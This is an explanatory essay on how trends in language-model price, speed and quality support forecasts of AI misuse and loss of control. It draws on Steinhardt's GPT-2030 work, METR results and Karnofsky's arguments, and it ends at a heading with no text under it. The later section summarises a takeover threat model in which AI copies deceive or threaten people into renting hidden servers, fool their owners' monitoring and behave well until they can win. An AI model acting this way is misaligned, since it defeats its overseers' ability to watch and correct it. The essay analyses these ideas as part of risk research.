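# How trends in the cost, speed and quality of language models support arguments about future AI risk

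## What cost, speed and quality mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces words that are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do programs that write software, search the web or carry out long jobs with little supervision. Over the past five years, the models have become much better at hard tasks, and the price of any given level of ability has dropped steeply. Many forecasters extend these trends and conclude that AI systems will soon be able to do serious harm, either because people misuse them or because people lose control of them. Others look at the same figures and expect people and institutions to slow the pace of change. Both groups base their arguments on figures for cost, speed and quality, and each of those terms covers several measurements.

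### Tokens, parameters and compute

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word news story is roughly 1,000 tokens. The model consists mostly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token. In training, the developer runs the model over text that often runs to trillions of tokens, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the trained model to get output.

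Compute is the amount of calculation that training or inference takes, and also the hardware that supplies it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND for training, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so halving the parameters roughly halves the calculation per token. This is why developers work so hard at making small models good. Calculation per token is less closely tied to total size in a "mixture-of-experts" model, which contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

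Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most of their developers keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. An agent is a running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to the results.

### Three ways to state a price

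Vendors usually quote prices per million tokens, with separate rates for input and output. The cost per task is those rates multiplied by the number of tokens the task uses, so price per token and cost per task can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, for 2 cents. If a newer model costs $5 per million but uses 20,000 tokens, including its intermediate reasoning, the answer costs 10 cents.

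*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures price changes across the market over 2025 and 2026, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of an unchanged model fell by about 10% a year. After adjusting for the improving quality of the models on sale, the price fell by about half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because models that reason at length raised token use faster than token prices dropped.

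Forecasters of AI risk rely mostly on cost at fixed performance, which is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models). In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) call this the "price of thought" and estimate that it is falling 13-fold a year. The measure holds the score constant and lets everything else vary, including the model, the vendor and the number of tokens.

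The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of getting the best available result rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked both from April 2024 to November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price for those tokens. A given score became roughly 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while running whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Engineers find cheaper ways to reach a given score, but the record keeps rising, and each improvement can require far more computation. In one of the paper's examples, the price of inference falls tenfold, but one more percentage point of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in late 2024 to run its o3 model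 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The relevant price depends on the buyer. Someone with a small budget and bad intentions benefits as last year's abilities get cheaper, while a government or company that wants the strongest system available faces a rising price. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access to the strongest systems may become concentrated among such governments and companies.

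### Speed for one copy and for many

Serial speed is the number of tokens that one running copy of a model produces per second. Throughput is the number that a set of hardware produces per second across all the copies it runs. A cluster running 1,000 copies, each at a serial speed of 50 tokens per second, has a throughput of 50,000 tokens per second. Doubling the hardware doubles the throughput but does not change the serial speed.

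Throughput matters most when a model has to answer a thousand unrelated customer letters. In a long proof, each step depends on the one before, so the speed of a single copy matters more. At 50 tokens per second, a 900,000-token chain of reasoning takes five hours, however many other copies run alongside it. One way to speed up a single copy is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in parallel. According to van Duijn and colleagues, this makes the model up to two or three times faster with no loss of quality.

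Speed also affects quality. Many models now give better answers when they generate more intermediate reasoning, and researchers call the computation this uses inference-time compute. A model that generates tokens faster can do more reasoning in the same amount of time.

### Scores, task length and judged work

Benchmark scores are the most common measure of quality because they are easy to collect and compare. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of software engineering problems. A score alone doesn't show how much the developer or tester paid to get it. Gundlach and colleagues found that performance on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast once they controlled for the cost of running the test.

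Task length is a scale that people outside the field can understand more easily. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person takes. If a model succeeds at half of the programming jobs that take a professional four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, which matters a good deal if nobody is checking the output.

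Judged work, in which a model gets a real assignment and someone who knows the job assesses the result, comes closest to what an employer would pay for. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report in which the group tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work. Such assessments take expert time, so they yield far fewer data points than exams that a computer can mark.

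### Scaling laws

Much of the confidence in extending AI trends comes from scaling laws, formulas relating a model's performance to the resources that go into it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured the loss of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Loss is a number that reflects how badly a model predicts the next token. When data and compute were plentiful, it followed the formula L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N₀ a constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95, a dependable but small gain. Halving the loss through size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to train bigger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), based on more than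 400 trained models, found instead that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and, at a quarter of the size, was much cheaper to run. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt part of the data and disputed some of the published margins of error, but its results still supported the equal-growth rule.

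Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. It doesn't include the cost of inference, so developers who expect heavy use now deliberately train on more tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which made training more expensive but produced a small model that is cheap to run. Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a large one. Both methods lower the cost of a given level of performance.

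Loss measures ability only indirectly, though. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a dispute over skills that seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. Critics attribute many of these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. For example, if a correct answer needs ten right tokens in a row, raising the accuracy on each token from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%. Smooth improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore still surprise people who look only at test scores.

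### Reading a rate and extending it

Roodman and Bye report the fall in cost at fixed performance as 47% per quarter. To turn that into a yearly figure, work with what remains. After one quarter 53% of the price is left, and after four quarters 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079, or about 8%. Dividing 1 by 0.079 gives the 13-fold drop. Adding four falls of 47% would give 188%, which is impossible for a price. The same steps work for any quarterly rate:

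| Fall per quarter | Left after a year | Yearly drop | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.5-fold | 20 months |
| 32% | 21% | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |
| 47% | 8% | 13-fold | 3.3 months |
| 66% | 1.3% | 75-fold | 1.9 months |

Economists often prefer to express price declines in log points, where a fall of x leaves a fraction e^(−x) of the original price. Zhu's quality-adjusted decline of 0.73 log points a year leaves 48% of the price, which is the "about half" given above. Yearly factors also multiply, so a price that falls 13-fold a year falls 169-fold in two years. In Roodman and Bye's illustration, that would cut the price of a $50,000 car to $296.

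Few people have good instincts about numbers that compound like this. In introducing a 2023 forecast of what language models would be like in 2030, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt distinguished zeroth-order from first-order forecasts. A zeroth-order forecast starts from today's systems and adds whatever improvements feel reasonable. A first-order forecast extends the past rate of change, while allowing for reasons it may slow down or speed up. Steinhardt argued that zeroth-order forecasts underestimate progress in a fast-moving field. If a task costs $1 today, guessing that it will cost 50 cents in two years may feel bold, but a 13-fold yearly fall would bring it to about 0.6 cents. Much of the skill in first-order forecasting lies in allowing for slowdowns.

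Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, also uses trend extrapolation as its baseline. The compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI projects that the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times the compute of those in 2025, which is consistent with five more years of fourfold growth (a factor of 1,024). Where no benchmark covers a task, or models have yet to make progress on it, there is no trend to extrapolate. For that reason, Epoch AI did not try to predict when AI would be able to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person.

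### The argument in four premises

A falling price is not in itself a danger. To get from the trends to a forecast of serious harm, an argument needs four premises:

1. **The trends are real.** A given performance is getting cheaper, models are running faster or in greater numbers, and rising scores reflect rising ability.
2. **They will continue.** Money, chips, electricity, data and new ideas will hold out long enough for the extrapolated systems to exist.
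3. **Systems on trend could do great harm.** They could do it in the hands of people who misuse them, or by acting in ways that people can no longer stop.
4. **Defences and institutions will not adapt in time.** Security measures, laws and working practices will change more slowly than the systems do.

Each disagreement about the forecast is about one of these premises. Someone who doubts that exam scores predict performance in real jobs disputes the first, and someone who expects investment to run out disputes the second. A person can also accept all the price data and projections but reject the conclusion, arguing that dangerous acts need more than cheap thinking or that defenders get the same cheap tools.

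The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is 41%. That is far from certain, but very high for the probability of a catastrophe. A false premise wouldn't prove that AI is safe, since systems well below the trend could still cause harm.

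## The misuse argument and Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* is still the clearest argument for misuse risk based on the cost, speed and quality of language models. Published in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4, it describes "GPT2030", a hypothetical language model with the abilities, speed and hardware that past trends imply for 2030. The main estimates are medians, and the ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's uncertainty. He therefore expected the true value to fall outside each range about half the time, and he thought the ranges were probably still too narrow.

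| Property | Median for 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one copy | 5 times human | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work that the training compute could buy | 1.8 million human-years | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Learning shared between copies | 2,500 human-years a day | none given |

On quality, Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to outperform people at coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at protein design. He based this on what models could do in 2023 and how fast they were improving. GPT-4 had beaten a strong human baseline on a set of programming puzzles, and Google's Minerva had reached 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems, up more than 30 points in a year. His hacking forecast relied on models' general coding skill and their ability to search through far more code than a person would have the patience to read. For mathematics, he gave a 50% chance that GPT2030 would prove more of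 five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics* than the median mathematics professor at UC San Diego, and do it faster.

### How fast a person thinks

Saying that a model works at five times human speed requires a figure for human speed. Steinhardt used 380 words per minute, a published estimate of how fast people think in condensed inner speech. People read at about 300 words per minute and can listen to sped-up recordings at about 400, but they talk at only 160. At four tokens to every three words, 380 words is about 500 tokens. When Steinhardt timed OpenAI's models in April 2023, GPT-4 produced 493 tokens per minute, about the same as the human figure, and the smaller GPT-3.5 produced 1,641.

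That baseline for human thinking speed is uncertain. The same estimate puts thought at about 4,200 words per minute if condensed thoughts are expanded into full sentences, which would make GPT2030 roughly half as fast as a human. Steinhardt's November 2023 follow-up, *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, uses about 4 tokens per second, or 240 per minute, which is half his earlier figure. Word counts also don't measure the value of a model's output, which may be finished code that would take a person far longer to write than to think about, or may be padding. Steinhardt advised picturing a sped-up worker with an odd set of skills rather than a sped-up human.

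### From GPT-3 to 1.8 million years of work

An organisation that has just trained a model owns or rents enough hardware to run a great many copies of it. Steinhardt measures this capacity as the amount of work the model could do if the organisation used as much compute for inference as it used for training.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Producing one token takes one forward pass, a single run through the whole network, which for GPT-3 is 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations. The training compute is therefore enough for about 9 × 10¹¹ forward passes, or that many tokens. A person thinking at 500 tokens per minute, day and night, would get through 263 million tokens a year, so the same compute could produce about 3,400 years of work at that pace.

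A simpler calculation gives the same number. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as inference, so the compute for a training run is enough to run inference on about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens, that is about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. The model's size cancels out, so this number depends only on how much text the model trained on.

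Steinhardt combined two forecasts of the largest training run in 2030. One extrapolated from more than 500 past models and gave 4.7 × 10²⁸ operations, and the other, from the forecasting site Metaculus, gave 2.3 × 10²⁷. He settled on 10²⁸, about 33,000 times GPT-3's total. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters and training tokens each grow with the square root of compute. The square root of 33,000 is about 180, which raises GPT-3's 3,400 years to roughly 620,000. He then multiplied by four, for a result of 2.5 million years, because GPT-3 was about four times too big for its training compute and a model of the right size would have trained on four times as many tokens.

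The last adjustment is for data. If good text ran out, the factor of 180 might shrink to 8. If developers used models to write new training text, it might rise to 300, because each useful example would take more computation to make. Steinhardt took 100 as a central guess and published an estimate of 1.8 million years. But 3,400 × 4 × 100 is 1.36 million. An estimate of 1.8 million would need a factor of about 132, and Steinhardt's post doesn't explain the difference.

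It matters less than other choices in the calculation:

| Assumption | Human-years of work |
|---|---|
| Published median | 1.8 million |
| Stated factors of 4 and 100 | 1.4 million |
| 10²⁸ operations at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter | 2.1 million |
| Published median, with people at 4 tokens per second | 3.8 million |
| Published median, with people at 4,200 words per minute | 160,000 |

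The answer depends more on the choice of human baseline than on anything about the models. The pessimistic case for data, at least, has already proved wrong. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3. By the three-to-one rule, the compute for that training run could generate about 170,000 human-years of the same model's output.

### The 2.4-month deadline

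Steinhardt adds that copies running at five times human speed could do the 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, a fifth of a year. The division is right, but the speedup requires extra hardware. A copy running at five times human speed produces five times as many tokens per second, which takes five times as much computation per second. So 1.8 million fast copies need as much hardware as 9 million copies at human speed.

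The training hardware may not be enough to finish the work in 2.4 months. If training took a year, the same machines would need another year to repeat that amount of computation, whether they ran many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Finishing in 2.4 months would therefore take five times the hardware. The original hardware would be enough if training had also taken only 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the post, Steinhardt allows up to 1.2 years for training and estimates 1.5 million copies at human speed, a sixth of the number needed to finish in 2.4 months.

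An organisation could rent more machines, and he points out that it might. Still, the difference is large in human terms. Fitting the work into 2.4 months would match about 39 million people working 40-hour weeks, nearly the labour force of Germany. Spread over a year, it would match about 8 million. (He also notes that a developer could push single copies to 125 times human speed by giving up most of the total output.)

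### Learning shared between copies

All copies of a model have the same parameters, so a change computed from one copy can be applied to all of them. Steinhardt describes a scheme for this that he credits to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Each copy turns its conversations with users into small parameter changes, and a central server averages these and sends the result back to every copy. A million copies running at human speed would gather a million days of experience each day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds down to 2,500.

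He reaches the million copies both from the training hardware, as above, and from demand. ChatGPT had about 13 million daily users in January 2023, and he estimated their total at 50,000 person-days of text per day, assuming a few minutes of text each. At that rate, a service with 250 million daily users would produce about a million person-days of text per day.

The argument is weak where it moves from experience to learning, and the 2,500 years are better read as a measure of exposure. Steinhardt argues that averaging over so many copies loses little, since developers already train on batches of millions of examples at a time. But a million conversations on one day are highly repetitive, and a model would learn little from the thousandth request for the same cover letter. One commenter on the forecast raised a deeper problem. A person with 2,500 years to study would look for gaps in their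 own knowledge, follow a subject for decades and go back to connect what they had learned. A model in this scheme gets feedback only on whatever people ask, and people tend to ask for things they expect it to do well.

### From a large workforce to misuse

These estimates describe a large, fast, adaptable workforce, but Steinhardt notes three limits on it. First, its skills differ from people's, and it will be bad at some tasks they find easy. Second, experiments take time and money however fast the models run. Third, it lacks autonomy. In 2023 a model could produce only a few thousand tokens of connected reasoning before it got stuck. Steinhardt roughly guessed that GPT2030 would last several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it, which at five times human speed means a check every several hours.

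Work is therefore most exposed to GPT2030 when it suits the model's skills, needs only data the model can collect quickly, and either splits into parts the model can do reliably or has an automatic test of success. Mathematics meets all three conditions, because it takes only thinking and writing, and software can check a proof.

The core of the misuse argument is that hacking also suits GPT2030. Searching one program for one kind of flaw is a small, well-defined job, and an attempted break-in either works or fails, so the model gets clear feedback. Having to interact with the target is a constraint, but the model can practise beforehand on open-source software without anyone noticing. Because GPT2030 would be fast and could run as many copies, its operators could launch sophisticated attacks on a great many targets at once. They would have much less need to choose among targets than a human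 team, whose hours are limited.

Steinhardt's second route is manipulation. Con artists get good by practising on hundreds of people. A model talking to a million users at once would gain a million hours (114 years) of practice in one hour, and could use it for one-on-one persuasion or slanted news stories. Manipulation fits his own criteria less well than hacking does because, although a fraudster can count the money coming in, a propagandist has no quick way to tell whether a reader has changed their mind.

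In biology, the difficulty of running experiments can limit misuse. *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* describes a scenario in which a terrorist group steals a model with superhuman knowledge of proteins, recruits a few biologists and spends two years making a virus deadlier than natural ones. Steinhardt consulted two biology experts, who leaned towards thinking this exact plan was infeasible because the group couldn't test and refine the virus on human subjects. They thought other routes, which he doesn't describe, could more plausibly kill 1 to 10% of the world's population. He ranked this scenario the least plausible of his four.

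The forecast is vaguest about who would control the workforce. The 1.8 million years of work would belong to the organisation that trained the model, probably a large company or a government. A criminal gang would have to steal that capacity or buy some of it, and falling prices would make buying it easier. At an illustrative $10 per million output tokens, one human-year of text costs about $2,600, so $100,000 buys 38 years of work. If the price of the same performance falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimate, $100,000 would buy about 6,400 years of work two years later. Practice at manipulation would be harder to buy, because it comes from running a service with millions of users.

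Steinhardt's *Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* (October 2023) argues that if only a few actors have advanced AI, the dangers are mass surveillance and war. Autonomous weapons would also remove the check that soldiers provide by being able to refuse orders. If many actors have advanced AI, the danger is that more of them could make weapons. Steinhardt thinks misuse of AI is harder to police than misuse of nuclear technology, because a general-purpose tool can do harm in ways nobody listed in advance and because digital files are easy to copy and hard to trace.

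All this supports the premise that language models could do great harm if current trends continue. The June forecast contains little about whether defences would adapt, and several commenters objected that defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. One argued that an attacker who spends 100 hours may beat a defender who spends 10, but that even 100,000 hours of attack may fail after 1,000 hours of defence, because at some point the defender can prove the software correct. Another replied that much of the world's software never gets fixed, and cited a survey of 127 home routers in which 46 had received no security update for a year. The argument that defenders could fix flaws first is much stronger for a big software company than for the owner of one of those routers.

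### The record on capabilities

Three and a half years later, the forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics look too slow. In 2023 the median Metaculus forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, was 2028. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold.

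Research mathematics followed within about a year. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running, which is the kind of effort Steinhardt had in mind. The proof has passed a computer check, but the agents' share of the credit is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, along with AI-written proofs of a major conjecture about the limits of computation, VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described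 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Nobody seems to have run the combinatorics test on the San Diego faculty, but there would now be little doubt about the result.

In coding, *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard*, which grades a different set of predictions, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 80% in mid-2026 on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard set of software engineering problems. That score is high, but it comes with no human score for comparison. In hacking, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network unaided, though no one was defending the network and a setup error gave the model some extra access.

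Some critics in 2023 rejected the superhuman forecasts outright. One argued in a Twitter thread that transformers, the type of network behind these models, learn shortcuts that work on familiar problems instead of the general method, and that more data or compute would not fix this. Others answered that developers had seven years to find better designs, and that a model with even simple supporting software can do more than the network alone. The critic may have been right about shortcuts, but the model's method doesn't matter if its proof passes a computer check or its attempt to hack a system succeeds. The objection is stronger for work where nobody can check the answer.

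### The record on autonomy

Steinhardt expected limited autonomy to be the most important constraint, and it has loosened quickly. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recounts guessing in January 2026 that the best 50% time horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within two months, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

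METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is "several human-equivalent days", so on this measure the forecast for 2030 came true about four years early.

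The two measures are not quite the same. Steinhardt was guessing how long a model could work without help, and if the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the model fails half the time on tasks that long. Ordinary office work also looks very different from METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon for Google's (about 9 minutes).

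For the misuse argument, the longer figures may be the better guide to the technical part of an attack, because breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, unlike much office work. The shorter figures seem more relevant to choosing a victim, staying hidden and getting away with the money, which are messier tasks.

The details of Steinhardt's forecast for machine-learning research have held up well. He expected models to run experiments and write up the results while people chose the direction and judged the output. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's new tests, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

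### Misalignment and AI research

One reader commented that Steinhardt had conspicuously left out misalignment, the risk that a system pursues ends its developers never intended. The reader argued that GPT2030 would understand its own situation and, with the right supporting software, pursue goals, and saw no reason why it wouldn't be a powerful adversary in its own right. The same reader doubted that autonomy would stop at a few days, arguing that a model that could work reliably for a day on many kinds of task would soon learn to work for months. Another commenter replied that even good employees report to a manager every few days because they lose track of what the manager wants. So far, the measured time horizon has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate, without the sudden jump the first reader expected.

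*Intrinsic Drives and Extrinsic Misuse* took up the missing subject, misuse, four months later and concluded that it makes misalignment worse. People who train a model to attack others reward it for spreading and gathering resources, and they are also less likely to take precautions. In one scenario from *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, a government builds a model to attack a single target, much as North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014. The model makes smaller versions of itself to fit the computers it infects. Some of these versions lose the restriction to the chosen target and come to dominate because they spread fastest. Although nobody wanted this, they disable most of the world's computers.

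Steinhardt considered this one of his two most plausible scenarios. He expected systems that could also plan as well as a person around 2035. Given such a system, he put the chance that something like each of his four scenarios was possible at between 3% and 20%. The chance of a scenario actually happening would be lower, since someone or something would have to try it and succeed. This scenario still changes the misuse argument, because if an attack with a limited aim can get out of control, the number of people who want a catastrophe is a poor guide to the risk of one.

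The other omission was the effect of AI on AI research. Steinhardt expected models to speed up machine-learning experiments, but he didn't account for this in his dates. Commenters pointed out that if GPT2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a model from 2027 would already speed it up somewhat, so GPT2030's abilities would arrive before 2030.

There is now some evidence for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can check this only to a limited extent, because Anthropic redacted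 most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings.

The speed-up can't explain the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, before the faster period began. It also affects some of the 2030 estimates more than others. Better research can bring a given ability forward by years, but the estimate of 1.8 million human-years is based on projected training compute. Growth in compute depends on chips, power stations and money, so research software does much less to speed it up.

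## The argument that many fast AI workers could escape human control

In Steinhardt's forecast, the AI workforce belongs to whoever trained the model and mostly follows orders. People who argue that humans could lose control start from similar numbers but suppose that the copies work together towards their own goals. They think humanity could lose a contest with the copies even if the copies were no smarter than humans, and that AI systems doing AI research could lead to such a contest before anyone was ready.

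### Numbers without superior intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that the danger of an AI takeover doesn't depend on superintelligence. Older accounts usually feature a machine so far beyond human ability that it can invent decisive weapons or manipulate anyone it talks to. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers a model that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. Like Steinhardt, he estimates how many copies the training hardware could run after training.

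Karnofsky based his figures on a 2020 report by Cotra about how much compute human-level AI might need. He assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

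Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run one copy is close to Steinhardt's, but his total looks too high because he assumes 100 times as much training compute as Steinhardt does without making the finished model need any more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10³⁰ operations would need about 15 times as much compute to run as he assumed, and the same training compute would then provide about 21 million years of work. Done in a single year, that work would require several times as many people as the US armed forces have, but less than half a percent of the world's working-age population. Developers who train smaller models on more data could run more copies.

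In Karnofsky's account, the first workforce could grow to billions of copies. Copies with the skills of engineers, scientists and traders could earn money, rent more hardware and work out how to run more copies on the same chips. Speed would add to their advantage. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of copies working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on a cluster of the size he expects by about 2027. At 50 times human speed, a copy would do 400 hours of thinking, or ten working weeks, while a person slept for eight hours. Amodei notes that slow software and the physical world may limit this speed advantage.

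Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they would need only a modest amount of hardware safe from shutdown and would have several ways to get it. They could get people to rent servers for them by paying, deceiving or threatening them. They could also exploit security holes in their owner's systems, so that the monitoring showed ordinary work while they did something else. Most of them would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people do before a revolution. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough to stop the AIs. Running only a few copies might not help, since one that escaped could rent hardware and make more copies of itself.

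This part of the argument is much more speculative than the arithmetic. Millions of copies would have to agree on a plan and hide it from people who can record everything they write. Copies of one model share the same parameters and may well share the same aims, but that is no reason to expect models from rival companies to take the same side. Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power between AI systems is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks this answer fails if the systems' goals differ from ours and they are willing to coordinate against us.

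### How AI research could speed itself up

Karnofsky's population of AI workers grows partly by acquiring hardware, but a feedback loop could also enlarge it without new hardware. AI workers would improve algorithms, better algorithms would make AI workers cheaper and more capable, and the larger workforce would do more research. Writers on AI call this recursive self-improvement or, if it keeps accelerating, an intelligence explosion. Whether it keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find.

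Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much AI a given amount of compute provides. If r is 1.25, one doubling of efficiency takes 1/1.25 = 0.8 doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies total effort by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1.74 times as much research as the one before. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, because the same hardware now does twice as much, so the research takes only 1.74/2 = 0.87 times as long. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

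| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | about 1,500 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 1.7 times | 13% shorter | 5.8 months |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This range covers the whole table. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

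The table assumes that twice as many workers do twice as much research. In practice, workers duplicate each other's work and wait for computing time to run experiments. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying the exponent by a second number, p. If p is 0.5 and r is 1.25, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last instead of 13% less. A p below 1 makes these changes smaller, but progress still speeds up only if r is above 1.

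Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. It then speeds up or slows down according to r, which shrinks as software nears its physical limits. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. For comparison, GPT-2 came out three years before the first ChatGPT.

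They call all this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Holding hardware constant makes the forecast conservative, but they also assume that nobody pauses to understand the new systems or check that they are safe.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extended the argument to other technologies in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that new weapons and other developments would then force people to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another.

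### AI 2027 and the models that followed

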